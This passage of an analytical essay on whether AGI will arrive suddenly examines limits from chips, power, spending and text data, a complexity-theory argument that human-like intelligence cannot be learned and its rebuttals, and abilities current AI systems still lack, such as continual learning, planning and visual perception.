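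Multiplying the three factors also understates how much they depend on each other. Researchers need computers to test new algorithms, and investors put in more money when models improve. A shortage of chips could therefore slow progress on algorithms too.

### Chips and electricity

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) makes one of the most detailed cases that hardware will hold AGI back. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 46 percent chance that the world would expand chip and power production enough by 2043, assuming the earlier technical steps had succeeded. Their estimate depended on how many silicon wafers AGI would need, since about 100,000 would be easy to make but a billion would be nearly impossible.

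They also gave a 30 percent chance that war would derail progress, and noted that sanctions after a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would stop most of the world's production of AI chips. The risk to the chip supply is serious, but losing it would delay AGI, and we can infer little from a delay about how suddenly AGI would arrive afterwards.

Anthropic's disclosure suggests that training a strong model takes relatively few chips. Nesov guesses that Anthropic trained some of its Opus models with the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If each chip runs at 40 percent of that rate, 25,000 of them do 10²⁶ operations in about 116 days. Each draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so the whole run needs about 35 megawatts. A one-gigawatt site could power almost thirty such runs at once.

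Power becomes a limit if developers rely on size alone for much further progress. A training run a thousand times larger on the same chips, over the same period, would need 35 gigawatts, about as much electricity as Great Britain uses on average. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* projects that AI will need gigawatts of power by 2030 if scaling continues. According to The Decoder, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper on AGI safety also puts power first among the four limits on training. The usual reply is that better algorithms alone could deliver the same thousandfold gain without extra electricity, which would take a little over six years if efficiency improved threefold per year.

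### Money

Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 at almost $10 billion, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. The company spent $433 million on computing in 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year.

Investors have so far paid for this growth, but it cannot last long at that rate. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold each year, it would pass $2.5 trillion a year in three years and exceed the output of the world economy within six. Industry-wide spending, which grows by a slower factor of 2.5, would also be limited by the size of the economy, but somewhat later. Of all the limits on hardware, this one most clearly has to take effect within a decade, unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster.

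Genewein and colleagues reply that AI could earn enough to pay for its own expansion, and that a field driven by better algorithms needs less new capital. The second point has better support. In the table above, growth in effective compute falls from 11.25 to 4.5 a year when spending levels off, but 4.5 is still very fast.

### Moving data between and within chips

Before a chip can calculate, it has to fetch numbers from memory, and the thousands of chips training one model have to keep exchanging their results. Genewein and colleagues warn that as models grow, moving data can take more time than calculating with it, so additional chips bring diminishing returns. The DeepMind safety paper describes another limit, a "latency wall". Each training step has to finish before the next one starts, and adding chips can't reduce the time a step takes to zero.

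Few public figures show how much capacity developers lose this way. Nesov estimates from Anthropic's prices that the chips serving its models may achieve about 40 percent of their rated performance; he had previously assumed 60 to 70 percent. If so, eliminating all the waste would let the chips do two and a half times as much computation. Effective compute currently grows by that much in less than five months.

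The losses might get worse in larger clusters, which would make better links or new kinds of chip more important. Developers can also avoid some of the problem by changing the model's design. In a mixture of experts, each word passes through only a small part of the network, so a model can have a trillion weights without using all of them for every word.

### Energy per operation and the price of an AGI worker

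Chips are far from Landauer's limit, but engineers reach a more practical limit much sooner. The easiest way to save energy in a transistor is to lower its voltage. But at room temperature, a conventional silicon transistor needs at least 60 millivolts to change the current through it tenfold, so if the voltage is too low, the transistor leaks current when it should be off.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected hardware to become at most about 100 times more efficient in 15 years, but thought it needed to become about 100,000 times more efficient to match the brain. They gave AGI only a 16 percent chance of costing less than $25 an hour by 2043, one of ten probabilities they multiplied to reach their final estimate of 0.4 percent for AGI by that year. Their definition of AGI was demanding, since it included cheap robots and nearly all human work.

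Their hardware forecast is fairly close to DeepMind's. DeepMind's growth rate of 1.5-fold a year gives a factor of about 440 over 15 years, while theirs is 100. They disagree much more with Carlsmith, because they estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, at least 100,000 times his central figure. If his figure of 10¹⁵ is right, the brain, which runs on 20 watts, is only about 35 times as energy-efficient as an H100 drawing 700 watts.

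How suddenly AGI could affect the economy depends heavily on which estimate is right. If human-level thought takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, one H100 could in principle run one AGI worker at human speed, and the company that trained the first AGI on 25,000 chips could immediately run about 25,000 workers. If it takes 10²¹, a single worker would need a million chips. Almost nobody could then afford to employ the first AGI, and its effects would spread only as the price fell.

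The wait for affordable AGI might still be short. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of computation for a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold every year. At that rate, an AGI worker that cost $25,000 an hour would cost about $25 after five years. The price customers pay for a given test score has fallen faster, by 13-fold a year on one average, and at that rate the same drop would take less than three years. High running costs could make AGI's effect on the labour market gradual even if its invention were sudden, but the change probably wouldn't last decades.

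### The stock of human text

Pretraining larger models takes more human text, and people write it much more slowly than developers can buy chips. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust the supply of high-quality text later this decade.

The problem became more pressing in 2022, when a DeepMind paper on the Chinchilla model showed how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data. Cotra had assumed that data needs grow a little more slowly than model size, but according to the Chinchilla result, they should grow in proportion. One reader of *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* compared Cotra's median requirement of 22 trillion pieces of data with an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of public text. The requirement was about seven times the estimated supply, which excluded private messages, audio and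 video.

Developers can generate more training data with models, but experiments have found that performance levels off or deteriorates over several generations if each model simply trains on its predecessor's output. Training works better when something improves the output before the next round. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from about 5 million games against itself. At each move the program searched through possible continuations, and training then taught its network to choose the better moves with less searching. Language models can do something similar if they spend extra computation on their answers and a reliable check picks out the good ones.

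Simulations are another source of training data. DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent on a huge collection of program-generated tasks, and more computers could produce more of them. For some models, this sort of training has overtaken pretraining as the largest use of compute.

Measurements of released models suggest that models can improve considerably after pretraining. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, gives almost identical pretraining losses for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. On Anthropic's combined index of ability, however, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. Nearly all of the gain therefore came after pretraining, when a lack of new human text matters less.

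This answer depends on being able to check the output. A program can tell who won a game of Go or whether a proof is valid, but it cannot easily tell whether a diplomatic strategy was wise. Training text may therefore remain scarce where developers have no good way to score an attempt. One commenter estimates that humans outperform language models after only a few billion tokens' worth of experience, at most a hundredth of what the models get. So the shortage comes partly from current training methods, and a method that learned as efficiently as a child would largely remove it.

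### Kaplan's claim about algorithms

According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model abilities over the past few years. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, even if nothing restrained its internal research. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish also attributes much of the recent improvement to algorithms and expects research done by AI to speed up progress further.

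Outside estimates attribute a large share of the growth to algorithms, but not clearly more than half. Because the yearly factors multiply, their shares should be compared using logarithms. With a factor of 3 for algorithms and 3.75 for physical compute, algorithms account for 45 percent of the growth. Genewein and colleagues mention a newer estimate of about 6 for algorithms, which would raise their share to 58 percent. Astral Codex Ten credits the improvement since 2020 to compute, although its own figures, 3.6 for compute and 3.0 for algorithms, are close to an even split.

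Anthropic knows its own models much better than outsiders do, and the disclosure did not obviously serve its interests. Some American laws use 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for regulating a model. Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵, which McCandlish expects to affect the company more than most of its competitors. He also believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than they do, so its experience may not apply to the whole industry.

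Algorithmic gains are hard to separate from gains in compute. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it to run experiments, do reinforcement learning and produce synthetic data. If a company spends a billion dollars on trial runs to find a better recipe and then trains the final model cheaply, the gain looks algorithmic even though finding it took a lot of compute. That would explain how Anthropic's spending could grow fourfold a year while most of its training runs stayed below 10²⁶ operations.

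His claim undermines the idea that AGI requires a training run too large for existing hardware, though it doesn't show that AI could do without large numbers of chips. The remaining case for premise 1 has to rest mostly on design obstacles, the things developers still don't know how to build with the compute they have.

### Compute and suddenness

Growth in compute gives little reason to expect a jump in ability. The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year for a decade, and most of the gain from algorithms has come from many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs. If ability depends smoothly on effective compute, it should rise smoothly too. According to Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, DeepMind's safety paper assumed that progress would be "locally continuous", without huge jumps from one system to the next.

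The exception is an overhang, a stock of compute that developers cannot yet use well but that one new idea could make valuable. A short pause creates very little overhang. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. If effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year, it increases by only about a third in six weeks.

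A company owns far more computing capacity than it uses to train one model. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a training run using 25,000 H100s for 116 days would cost about $140 million. Anthropic's current spending would pay for nearly 300 such runs a year. Customers and experiments use much of that capacity, but the company could reassign some of it within weeks. If someone found a training method that benefited greatly from larger runs, a developer could scale it up perhaps a hundredfold without building a new data centre.

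## The claim that human-like intelligence is intractable to learn

Some cognitive scientists argue that no way of learning from data, including ways nobody has invented yet, could produce human-like intelligence with a realistic amount of computation. If they are right, better algorithms can't make up for a shortage of chips in building AGI. Premise 1 would then be much stronger than most of its defenders intend, since the unsolved problem would be unsolvable in practice. The argument rests on a 2024 theorem about an abstract learning problem. The theorem may well be correct, but nobody has shown that it applies to learning from human behaviour.

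### Exponential growth and NP-hardness

Suppose a machine has *n* on-off switches, only one combination makes it work, and the only way to find that combination is to try them all. Ten switches have 1,024 combinations, fifty have about 10¹⁵, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. A computer that tries 10¹⁵ combinations a second would need about one second for fifty switches and 40 million years for a hundred. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more switches in the same time. A method that took *n*³ steps would need only a million steps for a hundred switches, and with it the faster computer could handle ten times as many switches in the same time.

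Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³, and intractable otherwise. For many important problems, nobody has proved which it is. One is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values meets all of a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". A proposed choice is easy to check, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds one that works when one exists.

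NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most experts believe that no such method exists, but this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, is unproven. Showing that a problem is NP-hard is therefore strong evidence, though not proof, that it is intractable.

### Dr. Ingenia's learning problem

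Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) present the theorem in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, trying to build human-like AI under ideal conditions. She can use any learning method, present or future, and draw as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, both written as strings of zeros and ones. They also grant that human thought is a form of computation, so some program that behaves like a person must exist. Dr. Ingenia only has to find one that fits in her computer's memory.

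The standard for success is very low. Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation *s*. A program that picked behaviours at random would choose a human-like one with probability |*B*ₛ|/|*B*|. Dr. Ingenia's program *A* has to do slightly better:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

The margin *ε*(*n*) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of *n*, the length of the string that describes the situation. Her method's chance of success can be just as small.

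Suppose a program has to continue a text by one word, and 100 of the 100,000 words in its vocabulary would be natural at that point. A random choice would succeed 0.1 percent of the time. To beat random choice by a margin of 1/*n*², with *n* = 1,000, the program would have to succeed 0.1001 percent of the time.

Van Rooij and colleagues call the task AI-by-Learning and use another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, to prove that it is intractable. In Perfect-vs-Chance, the input is a set of strings labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either a short, fast program can predict every label or no short program can predict them noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which. This is hard because labels produced by a simple, well-hidden rule can look random to anyone who hasn't found the rule. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard.

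The proof then works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Give it the examples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Run it several times, test each resulting program on new examples, and keep the best one.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

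Each step is fast, so the whole procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly and with high probability. Since that problem is intractable, no fast method for AI-by-Learning can exist.

### The conclusion about AGI

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call existing systems "decoys", which look human-like only because people have not tested them rigorously enough. They also argue that building one ability at a time would not help. If engineers could quickly build and combine the parts, they would have a fast method for building the whole, which the theorem rules out.

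A later article by van Rooij and Guest, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, puts the claim more vividly: "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI". A footnote allows that AI may predict or imitate people on "well-circumscribed tasks" and describes this as impossible only across all domains.

Even the limited version is hard to reconcile with language models. Van Rooij and colleagues apply their conclusion to language as a whole, and claim that existing systems fail to meet the theorem's low standard. But current models continue ordinary text with a natural word nearly every time, whereas the example above required a success rate of only 0.1001 percent. This does not strictly refute the theorem, which concerns what happens as situations become longer without limit. For the same reason, though, the theorem does not show how much computation is needed to learn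 to handle situations of any particular length, including those people actually face.

### Arbitrary data and human data

Guerzhoy (2024) raises the main objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem with examples from human behaviour, but their proof allows examples from any source that a fast program could imitate. Step 2 depends on this change, because the strings and labels of a Perfect-vs-Chance problem need not have anything to do with people. If a learning method worked well on human behaviour but failed on those strings, there would be no contradiction.

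If the method must work on every such source, the proof can succeed, but it then shows only that some rules are easy to follow and infeasible to learn from examples. Computer scientists have known this since the 1980s. Cryptography provides good candidates, such as programs that scramble messages quickly but whose output nobody can learn to predict by studying examples.

Guerzhoy shows that if this gap did not matter, the proof would also rule out learning tasks that programs can already learn. The proof uses no facts about human beings, so we could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition. The same argument would then show that no program can learn to label those photographs, which programs have done well since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

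Human behaviour has a great deal of structure that a learner can use. For example, chess players make legal moves, and people rarely write random strings of letters. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has implied that the proof's restriction to sources that a fast program could imitate is significant. But that restriction still admits countless sources that look nothing like human behaviour.

The gap also undermines the claim that Dr. Ingenia's task is easier than the real one. Van Rooij and colleagues gave her perfect data and a low standard, and inferred that real engineers must face a task at least as hard. But they also required her method to work on sources of data that no real engineer will encounter, which could make her task much harder.

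The journal that published the theorem, *Computational Brain & Behavior*, published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026. Van Rooij and Guest repeat the original conclusion without discussing the objection. Unless someone closes the gap, the theorem gives no reason to think AGI is out of reach.

### Hard problems that people solve every day

An NP-hard problem has no known method that is fast on every case, but many of its cases may be easy. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every place on a list and returns to the start. With 85,900 places, the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. Yet programs have solved a case of that size exactly, according to the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*. By 2007, they had also found a route for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible length.

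They do this by using the structure of the problem. Real places lie on a map, so a route that crosses itself can usually be made shorter. Programs can also discard enormous numbers of routes at once by calculating a length that none of them can beat. Delivery companies rely on such methods, and engineers routinely use programs that solve satisfiability problems in computer security.

Some kinds of structure remove the difficulty. If every condition in a satisfiability problem has only two parts, as in "A or B", a fast method can always solve it. Deciding that A is false forces B to be true, which may force something else, so a program can follow the consequences without trying every combination. Guerzhoy compares the argument about AGI to calling a particular satisfiability problem intractable without checking whether it has this easy form.

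A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, goes further and denies that complexity theory has any practical bearing on what AI can do, partly because the results mostly concern methods that use no randomness and must work on every case. This is only partly true of van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, which also covers methods that use randomness. Accepting approximate answers, as delivery companies do when planning routes, would not help either, because the theorem already sets the standard for success barely above chance. The way around the theorem is to use the structure of human behaviour, which the proof leaves out.

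An older argument from complexity concerns the problems an intelligent system has to solve, rather than how it learns. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that general intelligence must deal with the frame problem, which is roughly how to work out what a new event changes and what stays the same. This problem is intractable in general, but people don't solve it perfectly either, so AI would not have to. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks machines could surpass us without solving every NP problem quickly. They would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" we got from evolution.

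### What a sound proof would need

To repair the proof, someone would first have to define human-like behaviour mathematically. The definition would need to cover a whole family of possible human-like behaviours, broad enough that no single program fits them all, and the proof would have to show that this family is hard to learn. One fixed pattern of behaviour would not be enough, because a trivial "learning method" could ignore the data and print a program that produces that pattern. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that a program producing human behaviour exists. Nobody knows how to write the method that prints it, but that method would be fast, so a proof that no fast method exists would have to account for it.

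Guerzhoy doubts that it helps to look for the difficulty in a small part of what people do, such as carrying out a cipher with pen and paper. The cipher's results may be impossible to predict from examples, but the task may become easy to learn if the data include the person's working. Without the working and the secret key, the task is impossible but no longer interesting, since no human observer could do it either. People also mostly carry out procedures that someone has already written as computer code, which a learner could find in its training data.

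The proof would also have to cover learners that start with helpful assumptions (inductive biases). The image-recognition networks of 2012 were built to look for the same local patterns everywhere in a picture, which suits photographs. We don't know whether an equally suitable starting point exists for general intelligence, but human children are some evidence that it does. If thought is computation, as the theorem assumes, a child's brain is a computational system that acquires human-like behaviour within about twenty years. Evolution may have supplied much of the necessary structure, and it is an open question whether engineers can supply it too.

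In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) uses evolution to argue against the intractability claim. Physical processes on Earth produced beings with human-level language. If producing such beings is intractable, either P = NP or their appearance was exponentially unlikely luck. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe in such luck, but a simpler response is to doubt that the problem was intractable. The argument is weaker against practical limits, because evolution had a whole planet and billions of years. A process can succeed in nature and still require far more resources than any data centre could provide.

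Even a repaired proof might not apply to AGI. Dr. Ingenia succeeds only if her program does what a person might do, but AGI defined by economically valuable work has to do that work well. A system that kept accurate accounts by a method no person would use could count towards AGI and still fail her test.

### A barrier would stop gradual arrival too

If the theorem did apply to AGI, it would rule out gradual as well as sudden arrival by this route within any realistic time, which is a much stronger conclusion than the original argument's. Someone who expects decades of research to produce AGI therefore cannot use the theorem as support.

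Giving the theorem some credence also does not make a gradual arrival more likely relative to a sudden one. Suppose we think AGI will certainly arrive, with a 20 percent chance of a sudden arrival. If we then allow a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible, the chance of a sudden arrival falls from 20 to 18 percent and the chance of a gradual one falls from 80 to 72 percent. If AGI does arrive, the chance that it arrives suddenly is still 20 percent.

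A weaker result could support the case against a sudden arrival more strongly. Suppose the compute needed for learning doubled with each small increase in the complexity of the situations a system could handle, just as each extra switch doubled the number of settings. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, AI would gain about 3.3 such increases every year. Its abilities would improve slowly and steadily despite the exponential growth in compute, until someone found a method that avoided the doubling. But nobody has proved that the compute needed to learn human abilities grows this quickly.

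## What current systems still lack by design

Hardware is probably not the main obstacle to AGI, and nobody has shown that human-like abilities are infeasible to learn. Premise 1 therefore depends on abilities that current systems lack because of how developers build them. Critics have listed such abilities for years, and in 2026 researchers measured most of them. The results show that current systems no longer lack many of these abilities, but they still lack continual learning.

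### DeepMind's seven bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues list seven things that could slow or stop AI progress, with possible remedies or opposing pressures for each:

| Bottleneck | How it could hold AI back | What might counteract it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good training data runs out | Synthetic data, simulations, methods that learn from less |
| Money and resources | Investment, chips and energy cannot keep growing | Income from AI, more efficient systems |
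| Neural networks | Large pretrained networks cannot reach AGI | Additions to the current method, or a different one |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | AI that makes research more efficient |
| Abstraction | Systems trained on human concepts cannot form their own | Learning by interaction, many systems working together |
| Evaluation | Nobody can score superhuman work quickly and well | Automated tests, AI help for human judges |
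| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public anger lead to limits | Economic and military competition |

The list concerns progress from AGI to superintelligence, so most of it has little bearing on how close AGI is. But Genewein and colleagues also judge today's basic recipe insufficient for AGI, which they call a "relatively broad consensus". They think systems built this way, with fixed weights, still need a much longer working memory, continual learning, and robust decision-making in environments that react to their actions.

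Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the current method from paradigm shifts. An evolution is an addition that many researchers are already working on with the largest models. A paradigm shift, such as a completely new kind of network, is nearly impossible to predict. They expect AGI to need some evolutions, and they class longer memory and continual learning among them. If they are right, premise 2 looks weaker, since work on the missing parts is well under way.

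### Continual learning and lasting memory

A new employee gradually learns which customers pay late and which forms the tax office sends back. A language model used for the same job keeps the weights it had at release, however long the company uses it.

Further training can destroy a network's earlier skills, because the network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, and adjusting them for a new task can alter its behaviour on old ones. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, traces its discovery to experiments in 1989. The paper represents a learning system as a pair (*θ*, *s*), which experience can change. We can read *θ* as the weights and *s* as whatever else the system keeps, such as notes. Present agents learn on the job by changing *s* while *θ* stays the same.

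The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a system can gain from *s* alone. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that these two leading models initially scored only 0.43 and 0.18 percent.

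ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent in another, with the same weights. In the standard set-up, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In the other, the test software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed the history when it grew long. With notes alone, the score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent depending on how much the model reasoned before acting. With its reasoning preserved, the model scored at least 96.7 percent at every reasoning setting.

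OpenAI had already noticed the effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Correcting both problems raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

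So memory within a task was largely a problem with the software around the model, and engineers fixed it within months. Memory across tasks is harder. GPT-6 Astra's weights are the same after a hundred games as before the first, so it benefits from the experience only if someone gives it a record. Written records work well for lessons that fit into words, but less well for something like a nurse's sense that a patient looks worse than yesterday. A long record also takes time to read before every job.

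Several groups are trying to solve the problem more directly. Google Research has proposed *The sleep framework* to help language models retain knowledge as they continue to learn. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind their algorithm, continual backprop. He also thinks language models represent only about a quarter of intelligence. Sutton has more standing than most to make these claims, but he is also promoting a company founded on them, and the leading developers still release models with fixed weights.

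### Learning from few examples

Some critics take general intelligence to mean the ability to learn efficiently, rather than a large stock of skills. Skills go out of date as rivals change tactics and governments change rules, and in jobs such as research, much of the work is new every time. ARC Prize similarly defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

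By that standard, the game-playing systems of the 2010s were very poor. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the computer game StarCraft II only after imitating 971,000 human games and then playing against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years, which is more than a thousand human lifetimes of playing during every waking hour. Training takes so many examples partly because each one changes the weights only slightly. A large change would improve the system's performance on that example at the expense of the others.

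Language models can also learn within a conversation. Researchers showed in 2020 that a model given a few examples of a new task can often continue the pattern without any change to its weights. ARC-AGI-3 tests a more demanding version of this ability, because the system has to find its own examples by acting. Before the benchmark's launch, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and for each level it took the median number of actions among those who finished. GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning preserved, needed fewer actions than this median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could complete the games.

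The model was trained on far more text than anyone could read, and critics could object that the comparison ignores this, but the adults who played the games also had decades of experience. A company pays for training once for all copies of a model, whereas an employer with an unusual task mostly needs to know how quickly the system can learn it. ARC Prize raises a better objection, which is that the games are small and have fixed rules, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every game has a definite goal. ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

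The critics were right about AlphaStar, but their argument needs changing for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra can learn a new game quickly but can't make that learning permanent, so the remaining objection is mainly that it lacks continual learning. Inefficient training is still a handicap in fields with few public records. Transcripts of psychotherapy sessions, for example, are mostly private, so a model has little material for learning what a therapist picks up over years of practice.

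### Planning over nested goals

Most large tasks contain smaller ones. To organise a conference, someone has to book a venue. That involves comparing prices, which first requires finding out how many people will come. If the venue cancels, much of the plan has to change, but the goal stays the same.

A language model writes one piece of text at a time and has to keep its plan in the text it is working from. In the usual design, the model compares every piece of that text with every other, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Mistakes also accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of completing a hundred steps without an error, so on long jobs it must be able to notice and fix its mistakes.

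Models have improved quickly at tasks that need long-term memory and consistent planning. The essay *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?* named both as weaknesses in July 2025 and gave the video game Pokémon as an example. A year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed using only images of the game. Genewein and colleagues mention a more useful project, in which agents supervised by one engineer translated Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

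Broader evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often judges find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

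This is probably the most relevant result in this section to a definition of AGI based on economically valuable work. It shows very fast progress, but the best agent still falls short of the professional on most projects. Poor planning is one possible reason, but a project can also fail because the agent misread a drawing or made one careless mistake. Freelance projects also have a clear brief and an end, so they don't show how an agent would manage a department for a year.

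Researchers are trying to improve planning with world models, which learn how an environment responds to actions and let a system test a plan before acting on it. An ordinary world model makes errors when something differs from its training, such as an object that weighs less than expected. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes work by Ying Wang, Yann LeCun and colleagues on a world model that responds to such mismatches during planning. Other researchers are working on network designs whose computing requirements grow only in proportion to the length of the text.

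### Forming new concepts

The abstraction barrier in DeepMind's table is a hypothesis by Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's authors. Models learn from text in which people have already divided the world into concepts such as force and cause. Lerchner argues that a system can recombine those concepts but cannot discover fundamentally new ones by computation alone, without an experiencing agent to connect symbols to physical reality.

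Genewein and colleagues illustrate the idea by imagining a model trained on as much text as today's models, except that the text contains only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the concept of universal gravitation.

The mathematics of 2026 refutes the stronger claim, which some critics still made in 2025, that no language model had ever produced a correct new idea in any field. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which holds that if a network of points and lines stays connected when any single line is removed, some collection of loops covers every line exactly twice. AI systems also proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. AI proved the Aaronson–Ambainis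 conjecture on the limits of quantum speed-ups, and the proof-checking program Lean verified the proof. AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists a Lean version of the generalized hypothesis among the recent advances at the frontier of AI.

These results don't refute Lerchner's hypothesis, because people had already stated the problems in concepts they understood. A proof can require new ideas, and a conjecture that experts couldn't settle for decades probably did. But the proposed barrier is to finding concepts in raw observations, which mathematics doesn't provide. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing the hypothesis. GPT-6 Astra had to work out each game's mechanics from what happened on the screen, and it invented a compact notation for them. Still, working out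 the rules of a puzzle is a far smaller discovery than gravitation.

The thought experiment also sets a standard that almost no person meets. An educated person from 1600 would not have discovered general relativity either. Genewein and colleagues note that humanity took millennia to reach its present understanding, with whole societies contributing. Most valuable work, including most scientific work, uses concepts that other people invented. The barrier could therefore limit superintelligence without preventing AGI. Genewein and colleagues present it this way, as a reason a single system might stop improving near the human level.

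### Visual perception

Current models are poor at some things that people see at a glance. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues collected 544 easy questions, more than half of them about pictures. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four similar questions. At least three out of four people had to answer each family's original question correctly, and every question had to be one that at least one model got wrong during development.

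Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers from 18 models. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 percent of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 percent). In 40 percent of the cases where a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single element wrong.

On the full set of candidate questions, people did best on vision, with 84 percent correct, and worst on mathematics and algorithms, with 76 percent. The models did the reverse. This suggests a flaw in the models' design or training, since the pictures are not hard in themselves. A likely cause is that a model first converts a picture into a limited set of numbers and then reasons mostly in words. If the conversion loses the exact position of an arrow, later reasoning can't recover it.

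*HumanSightBench* (2026) found similar weaknesses across several kinds of task, including reading text in pictures, following objects and understanding space. Before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra, all eight models had failed 461 of the 2,876 items, or 16 percent, in all three attempts. When models from different companies fail the same items, the cause is more likely a shared limitation than one developer's mistake.

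Both tests select or emphasise difficult cases, so their scores don't measure how often a model misreads an ordinary photograph. How much they matter for AGI depends on the job, because a lawyer can work mostly from text but an architect or a radiologist can't.

### Consistent reliability

An assistant that is right 97 percent of the time may still need someone to check everything it does. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that if language models turned out economically disappointing, unreliability would be the reason.

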